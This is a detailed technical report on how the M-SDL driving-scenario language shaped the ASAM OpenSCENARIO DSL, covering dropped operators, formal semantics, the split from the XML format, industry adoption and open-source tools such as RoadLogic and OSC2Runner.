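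ASAM introduced an error of its own. Its 2022 text describes the overlap kinds `inside` and `full` in the same way, as secondary scenarios that take place within the primary one. In the M-SDL manual, `full` instead means that the secondary scenario covers the primary one, as when rain starts before a cut-in and stops after it.

OpenSCENARIO 2.0 only partly replaces `first_of`. An author can have a car drive until it reaches a junction or the ego brakes, whichever comes first. But `first_of` could also run two whole scenarios at once and stop when either one finished, leaving the other incomplete. ASAM's `parallel` requires each scenario to be fulfilled over its own part of the run, so an unfinished one would not count.

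The loss of `match` most directly affects Hollander's argument for dual interpretation. Suppose a tester wants a pedestrian to step out only if the surrounding traffic happens to produce a cut-in. With `match`, the tester could have the tool start the pedestrian when it detected the cut-in scenario. ASAM gave this kind of case in its concept paper as a reason for wanting dual interpretation. In the standard, a tool can still check a run against a scenario, but the tester has no operator for doing so inside another scenario. The tester can wait for an event such as a gap falling below 10 metres, but recognising a complete cut-in that way would take several linked events or code in another language.

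M-SDL's `try` relied on a scenario being able to fail at a particular moment, which triggered a `fail` event. ASAM's scenarios have built-in events only for their start and end. A run as a whole either fits the description or doesn't, so there is no moment of failure for `try` to handle. Dropping `try`, `repeat` and the old form of `if` also made the standard more strictly declarative than M-SDL.

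The standard also lacks one of the original twelve features, a way to say how likely each parameter value should be. Users had asked for it, and the concept paper showed an example with a normal distribution. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), the current version still has no built-in function for this, so users have to call external code.

### What ASAM added

ASAM's biggest addition to the language itself is a formal definition of which runs count as examples of a scenario. The M-SDL manual explains its operators in prose and examples, while ASAM defines them mathematically and illustrates the definitions with an M-SDL example called `two_phases`. In the example, a vehicle accelerates from a standstill to 10 km/h, then drives at 10 to 15 km/h. ASAM removed the M-SDL version's green truck and required the whole scenario to last 10 to 30 seconds.

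Let *v(t)* be the vehicle's speed in km/h at time *t*, and let the run last *T* seconds. The run fits the scenario if *T* is between 10 and 30 and there is some moment *s* for which:

- *v(0)* = 0 and *v(s)* = 10
- *v(t)* stays between 10 and 15 from *s* until *T*

Suppose the vehicle reaches 10 km/h at 4 seconds, overshoots to 18, drops back to 10 at 9 seconds and then holds 12 until the run ends at 20 seconds. This run fits the definition, which only requires that some dividing point between the two phases works, and 9 seconds does. A checker that started the second phase at 4 seconds would reject the run, because 18 km/h is too fast for that phase. A reader of the M-SDL manual might also have expected smooth acceleration in the first phase, which the definition doesn't require.

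Hollander needed precise rules like this for different tools to agree on whether a scenario had happened. But ASAM's 2022 text leaves the exact meaning of actions such as `drive` to whoever implements them, so two tools could apply the same rule for joining phases and still disagree about what happens within a phase.

ASAM also made `action` a separate type for basic behaviour that an author cannot break down further. In M-SDL, `drive` was simply another scenario.

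The domain model grew far beyond M-SDL's built-in actors. The current standard's contents list has 16 sections on the domain model and seven on the language (ASAM, 2026). The domain model sections cover road networks, traffic lights, weather and coordinate systems. Developing the model also involved deciding how to classify things. For example, the concept paper's draft model treats an animal as a traffic participant, because it moves by its own intention, but a ball kicked onto the road as an obstacle. Tools need to agree on such categories before they can exchange scenarios that use them.

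Units were not new, since M-SDL already accepted values such as `50kph`. What ASAM added was a way to define them within the language, by building them up from the basic units of the SI system:

```
type speed is SI(m: 1, s: -1)
unit kph of speed is SI(m: 1, s: -1, factor: 0.277778)
```

The first line defines speed as a distance in metres divided by a time in seconds. The second defines 1 km/h as about 0.278 metres per second. A company that needs another unit can add it in the same way.

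### Foretellix's claim to the core ideas

Shortly before the release, Foretellix's post *ASAM OpenSCENARIO 2.0* attributed the new standard's main strengths to the company's own work. It said Foretellix had introduced constraints, measurable coverage goals and modern software features in January 2017, "as part of the open M-SDL language".

The date is misleading in one respect, because M-SDL did not become open until September 2019. The ideas are also older than Foretellix. Engineers were using constraints, coverage and `extend` in e in the 1990s, and ASAM credits OpenSCENARIO 1.0 with the event-based way of running scenarios. The documents do support the narrower claim that Foretellix adapted these chip-testing ideas to driving and brought them to ASAM as a working language, and that ASAM adopted much of that language. According to the same post, Foretellix developed the standard jointly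 with "multiple dedicated partners".

Foretellix had a commercial interest in keeping the standard close to M-SDL, because it would then have less to rebuild. By its own account, the company had spent several years developing the engines that OpenSCENARIO 2.0 would need. It gave away the M-SDL manual but sold Foretify, the tool that turned M-SDL code into tests. Berman (2020), in *Delivering Self-driving Definitions*, reported that customers paid per developer or for simulation time. ASAM's *Members Profile* now also lists ready-made Foretellix scenario libraries that support the standard.

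Several things limited that advantage. The open licence let competitors study and implement M-SDL without paying, and by April 2020 more than 500 engineers from 250 organisations had downloaded the specification. The first two volunteers to approve changes to the standard's files came from PMSF and Ansys. Companies outside the project could also test the release candidate and report problems. The missing operators suggest that the group made its own choices.

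Foretellix still had a head start. ASAM recommended that each company contribute about 25 working days to the development project, while Foretellix arrived with a complete language, a manual and a tool that already ran M-SDL code. Other members could object to any part of M-SDL, but probably few had a finished alternative to offer.

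## How did industry receive M-SDL and the standard that followed?

M-SDL attracted partners and curious engineers within weeks, but there is much less public evidence that companies tested vehicles with it. The same is true of OpenSCENARIO DSL. Several tools now support OpenSCENARIO DSL, but the older XML format has much wider support.

### Partners, downloads and a pilot

Some customers helped to shape M-SDL before it was opened, and Hollander thanked them in Foretellix's *M-SDL, the autonomous vehicles verification language, is now open* (2019). On the same day, Foretellix announced a partner programme. Its members included the engineering company AVL, Volvo Group, the game-engine maker Unity, the testing organisations HORIBA MIRA and TÜV SÜD, three smaller simulation companies and two university research groups. Volvo Group was the only vehicle maker on the list, which Foretellix described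 as partial. The programme was meant to collect feedback and refine the language, so joining did not commit a company to using M-SDL in its own projects.

Four weeks later, Foretellix (2019) reported that 200 engineers from 130 companies and universities had downloaded the specification. At a trade show the same week, *AVT Expo Novi* (James, 2019) gave the figure as over 200 engineers from 120 companies. By April 2020, according to Foretellix, the total had passed 500 engineers from 250 organisations.

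Those figures show that M-SDL was well known in a small field, but not how many people wrote scenarios in it. Two engineers per organisation is about what one would expect if someone read the manual and passed it to a colleague. Some readers may have worked for competitors. The download was a document, so readers still needed Foretify or their own compiler to run any M-SDL code.

In March 2020, Mobility Engineering Tech named Volkswagen as one of the companies using M-SDL in pilot projects, but did not report what Volkswagen tested or any results. In the same article, Foretellix's chief executive, Ziv Binyamini, said engineers had told the company that the language's structure was useful even without automation. He also hoped that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA and the European crash-rating body Euro NCAP would one day use M-SDL to specify how much coverage a vehicle needs.

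### Competing languages

HORIBA MIRA called M-SDL "a rising star in the fierce battle" over a common scenario language. It had reason to be generous, since it was a partner and was adding M-SDL to its own services. Even so, in HORIBA MIRA's *Streamlining Vehicle Autonomy Development Through Scenario Language Standardisation* it treated the contest as undecided. The main alternatives each do something better than M-SDL or the standard that grew out of it:

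- OpenSCENARIO XML is better for tests in which vehicles must follow exact paths, and many more simulators can read it.
- Scenic, a research language from 2019, is better at expressing likelihood. An author can make a 20-metre gap common and a 5-metre gap rare, and Scenic draws tests in those proportions.
- GeoScenario is simpler. It uses XML and OpenStreetMap data, and the researchers behind GeoScenario2 have added detailed models of how drivers and pedestrians behave.
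- WMG SDL, from the University of Warwick, is better suited to mixed audiences. As its developers explain in *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems*, it has a plain-text level for regulators and system engineers and a separate formal level for machines.

WMG SDL also comes with Safety Pool, a scenario library that many organisations can use, as Hollander had hoped. Safety Pool stores its scenarios in the formal level of WMG SDL and translates them into OpenSCENARIO XML 1.1 so that ordinary simulators can run them. According to Safety Pool's *OpenX compatibility*, the translation is difficult because the two languages are built differently, so the software has to convert the meaning of each scenario rather than swap syntax piece by piece. The library's developers chose the XML format because it was "widely implemented".

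A team's choice of language often depends on its simulator, according to a review on Encyclopedia.pub, which lists two simulators for M-SDL, CARLA and SUMO. OpenSCENARIO's XML format has an advantage here. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which describes the standard in its XML form, reports that the widely used simulators CARLA, PreScan and CarMaker can all read it directly.

*VAST* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing cars that exchange data with other vehicles and live maps, describes the XML format as verbose and the DSL as still evolving and hard to learn. It settles on Scenic, although running Scenic required extending the simulation software.

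### From a planned merger to two standards

In its notes on the July 2022 release of OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM described a plan to merge the XML and DSL versions by the end of 2024. The merged version would be based on the DSL and able to express everything the XML format could, but it would not support the XML format itself. ASAM would then stop adding features to the XML format.

ASAM had set strict conditions for this. Users had to be able to convert any XML scenario to the DSL, and the converted scenario had to behave the same way when it ran. Version 2.0 did not yet meet these conditions. Some XML elements could be converted in several ways, and others had no direct counterpart.

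Conversion in the other direction is harder. In OpenSCENARIO XML 1.2, every parameter must have a default value, so a scenario file on its own is always concrete. An abstract overtaking scenario therefore has no single XML equivalent. A tool has to choose the speeds, distances and stretch of road, then write a separate file for each test. These files don't contain the rule that connected the values.

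On 11 January 2024, ASAM (2024) announced that its Technical Steering Committee had decided to split the versions into two standards. ASAM called further work on a merger "neither reasonable nor necessary" because the two occupied different places in the chain of testing tools. It assigned the XML format to predictable, highly precise scenarios and the DSL to large-scale testing. The trade publication eMove360 also cited partly different requirements and the advantage of separate timetables.

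ASAM's reasoning makes sense if the two formats are used one after the other. An engineer writes an abstract scenario in the DSL, a tool generates a thousand concrete tests from it, and a simulator receives each test as an XML file. In January 2018, Hollander had liked OpenSCENARIO for much the same role. The split also meant companies with large collections of XML scenarios would not have to convert them to keep getting new features.

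ASAM then stopped updating its migration guide. According to its *Backward compatibility*, ASAM leaves conversion to tool suppliers and expects them to build converters if there is market demand. The two standards now have separate release schedules. ASAM published DSL 2.1.0 on 7 March 2024 and 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026. Version 1.4.0 of the XML format came out on 19 May 2026.

ASAM still encourages the two groups to align their work but does not require it. They discuss changes to shared concepts, such as vehicles and actions, and record where they differ, but each group makes the final decisions on its own standard. They do not try to align the core languages. At a conference in June 2026, ASAM presented common definitions of traffic participants across its simulation standards, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *ASAM OpenX next level* (2026).

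Some vendors' pages are out of date or wrong about how the XML format and the DSL relate. Foretellix still says on its website that ASAM's roadmap will merge the XML format into the DSL. *Revisiting ASAM OpenSCENARIO V2.0* (2021, updated October 2024), by the simulation company Applied Intuition, describes the split correctly but also calls the DSL backward-compatible, although ASAM says the two formats are not compatible.

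### What commercial tools do with the DSL

Vendors can mean different things when they say a product supports the DSL. Foretellix's Foretify generates tests from DSL code, runs them and measures their coverage. Foretellix describes it as the first platform with "native" support, and also sells scenario libraries for driver assistance, motorway driving, trucks and mining vehicles. It calls these libraries the industry's largest and most comprehensive.

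In Applied Intuition's process, a test author first writes an abstract scenario in the DSL. The company's software then produces logical and concrete versions in Applied Intuition's own scenario language, which test engineers edit. A customer could take the original DSL file to another vendor, but any later edits would stay in Applied Intuition's format.

MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB and Simulink, offers a third kind of support. Its RoadRunner Scenario editor lets users draw scenarios and export them in both formats, according to *ASAM Standards Support in MATLAB, Simulink, and RoadRunner*. Exporting DSL code is much easier than running it, because the exporter does not have to solve any constraints.

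### RoadLogic and the search for valid tests

Open-source support arrived later. In March 2026, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, presented what they believe is the first open-source tool to generate simulations from DSL scenarios and check the results. RoadLogic works in five steps:

1. It converts the scenario into an automaton, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving from one to the next.
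2. It encodes the automaton as a planning problem, together with simple rules about how vehicles move.
3. A logic solver finds a rough plan that satisfies the conditions.
4. A motion planner turns the plan into paths that vehicles could actually drive, and a simulator runs them.
5. A monitor built from the same automaton checks whether the run matched the scenario.

This is dual interpretation on a small scale. The team tested seven scenarios that involved following, overtaking, changing lanes and avoiding an obstacle. In the first experiment, RoadLogic produced ten simulations of each scenario, and all 70 satisfied their descriptions. But many were nearly the same because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan.

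In the second experiment, the team picked starting distances and other values at random before running the solver, and generated 50 simulations per scenario. The results varied much more, but some runs broke the scenario's rules and others timed out. The tool had the most trouble with an overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to stay in its lane.

One of the overtaking runs met every condition but was not an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. The faster car moved left and got ahead, and then the slower car moved into the left lane behind it. No rule required the slower car to keep its lane, and adding one fixed the problem. People who write M-SDL scenarios also face this problem of missing constraints.

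RoadLogic handles only part of the DSL. It does not yet support events or roads other than highways, and the tests involved few vehicles. Its example code also uses M-SDL's form for distance ranges instead of the standard's.

### A compiler for CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator popular with researchers, and many of them run scenarios on it with a program called ScenarioRunner. In April 2026, Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, reported that such programs supported the DSL only partially and could fail on the standard's finished library files. They built a compiler with three stages:

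1. A parser reads the code and arranges it as a tree, without checking what the names refer to.
2. An analyser goes through the tree twice. It first lists every name, then connects each one to its definition and checks the constraints.
3. A generator builds a behaviour tree, which determines at each moment of the simulation what every vehicle should do, and connects actions such as `drive` to CARLA's own commands.

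In their main example, a truck cuts in front of the ego vehicle, which is driving at 35 km/h. The truck starts 5 metres behind it in the next lane and accelerates to about 55 km/h. Once the truck is 10 metres ahead, it cuts in and slows to 25 km/h. When the gap then shrinks below 12 metres, the ego vehicle changes lane and flashes its headlights. Both vehicles then stop before an obstacle.

The compiler ran this correctly, including the signals that the two vehicles send each other. But the scenario scripted the ego's escape as well as the truck's attack, so the example tested the compiler and not any driving software. The scenario also fixed the speeds and distances. Gamage and Gamage present the absence of an external solver as an advantage because solving takes time, but without one, the example does not show the compiler finding many valid tests from one loose description.

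This compiler also departs from the standard on `one_of`, which should select a single alternative. It instead starts all of them and stops when the first one finishes, as M-SDL's `first_of` did. The cut-in scenario depends on this behavior. It places "drive at 35 km/h" and "wait until the gap shrinks" inside a `one_of` so that the ego drives until the gap shrinks. A tool that followed the standard would choose only one of them. The ego might then keep driving with nothing to end that phase, so the same file could produce a different test.

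Gamage and Gamage also note that the compiler does not yet cover pedestrians' intentions, right of way at junctions or random weather, and that its Python code could slow down simulations with heavy traffic.

They also give typical file lengths of 20 to 50 lines for the DSL and 150 to 300 for XML. They do not explain how they arrived at these figures, so the comparison is best treated as a rough estimate. Their own cut-in script is 129 lines long, including comments and blank lines. The DSL is probably still shorter for most scenarios, but how much shorter depends on the scenario.

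### OSC2Runner

In June 2026 the same two researchers followed the compiler with a fuller system. In *OSC2Runner*, Gamage and Gamage (2026) recorded what the vehicles did during the cut-in and in a separate braking test. The ego vehicle reacted within 100 milliseconds, or two simulation steps, after the truck signalled that it had stopped.

In the braking test, a car stopped from 80 km/h three times. The DSL code set the braking to either as hard as possible (`asap`) or gentle (`smooth`). For comparison, the researchers calculated the stopping distance from *d* = *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is the starting speed and *a* is the peak deceleration.

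| Road | Instruction | Calculated distance | Simulated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | `asap` | 20.6 m | 28.3 m |
| Dry | `smooth` | 98.7 m | 95.2 m |
| Wet | `asap` | 70.5 m | 125.4 m |

The two instructions clearly had different effects, and the simulator's wet road limited how hard the car could brake. The extra 55 metres in the last row are harder to interpret. Gamage and Gamage attribute them to tyre slip and similar effects and treat them as a sign of realism. But the car's average deceleration was only about 2 metres per second squared, against a peak of 3.5, and a controller that braked too gently for part of the stop would give a similar result. A comparison with a real car would help to settle this.

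OSC2Runner's developers call its design compliant with version 2.2 of the standard but list full compliance with 2.2.0 as future work. The open-source tools cover different parts of the language. RoadLogic searches for valid tests but cannot handle events. OSC2Runner handles events in a widely used simulator, but in its published examples the test's author has already chosen the main values.

### Carmakers, and what Foretellix sells now

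ASAM lists 26 organisations as the DSL's authors, including BMW, Volvo Cars, Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, and the suppliers Bosch and DENSO. This is good evidence that large companies took part in ASAM's work, but weak evidence that they use the language. ASAM gives the same list for the XML format, so the list does not show which of the two standards a company worked on.

BMW wrote the test scenarios from the international regulation on automated lane-keeping systems as code that other companies could use. According to openMSL's *sl-3-1-osc-alks-scenarios*, it used OpenSCENARIO XML rather than the DSL. XML was a reasonable choice because the regulation largely prescribes what happens in each test, and this public work doesn't show whether BMW uses the DSL internally.

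Mazda is the clearest recent example of a carmaker using DSL-based software. MathWorks (2025) announced in February that Mazda was testing its automated-driving and driver-assistance systems with Foretify and MathWorks' simulation tools. Mazda's engineers convert recorded drives into simulated scenarios and look for gaps in coverage. MathWorks does not mention the DSL in the announcement, but Foretify is built on it, so Mazda probably relies on the language at least indirectly. Its engineers may not write any DSL code themselves.

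Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, is more explicit. *Torc Announces Strategic Collaboration with Foretellix* reports a multi-year agreement to use Foretify and says that the platform describes scenarios with OpenSCENARIO 2.0. Torc is also one of the standard's 26 authors. Both examples involve Foretellix's own product, so they are better evidence of demand for Foretify than of companies exchanging scenarios between rival tools.

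Foretellix now sells Foretify for training AI driving software as well as validating it. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *Foretellix Foretify Toolchain* (2026) describes the product as a "data-automation platform" that selects recorded drives and adds synthetic variations for both purposes. In October 2025 the company announced that it was integrating Foretify with Nvidia's Drive AV driving platform. Nvidia had already invested in Foretellix, according to MarkLines' *Foretellix, Israel to integrate safety and validation toolchain*. The combined product still includes coverage-driven testing, alongside data selection and Nvidia's AI models for generating simulated scenes.
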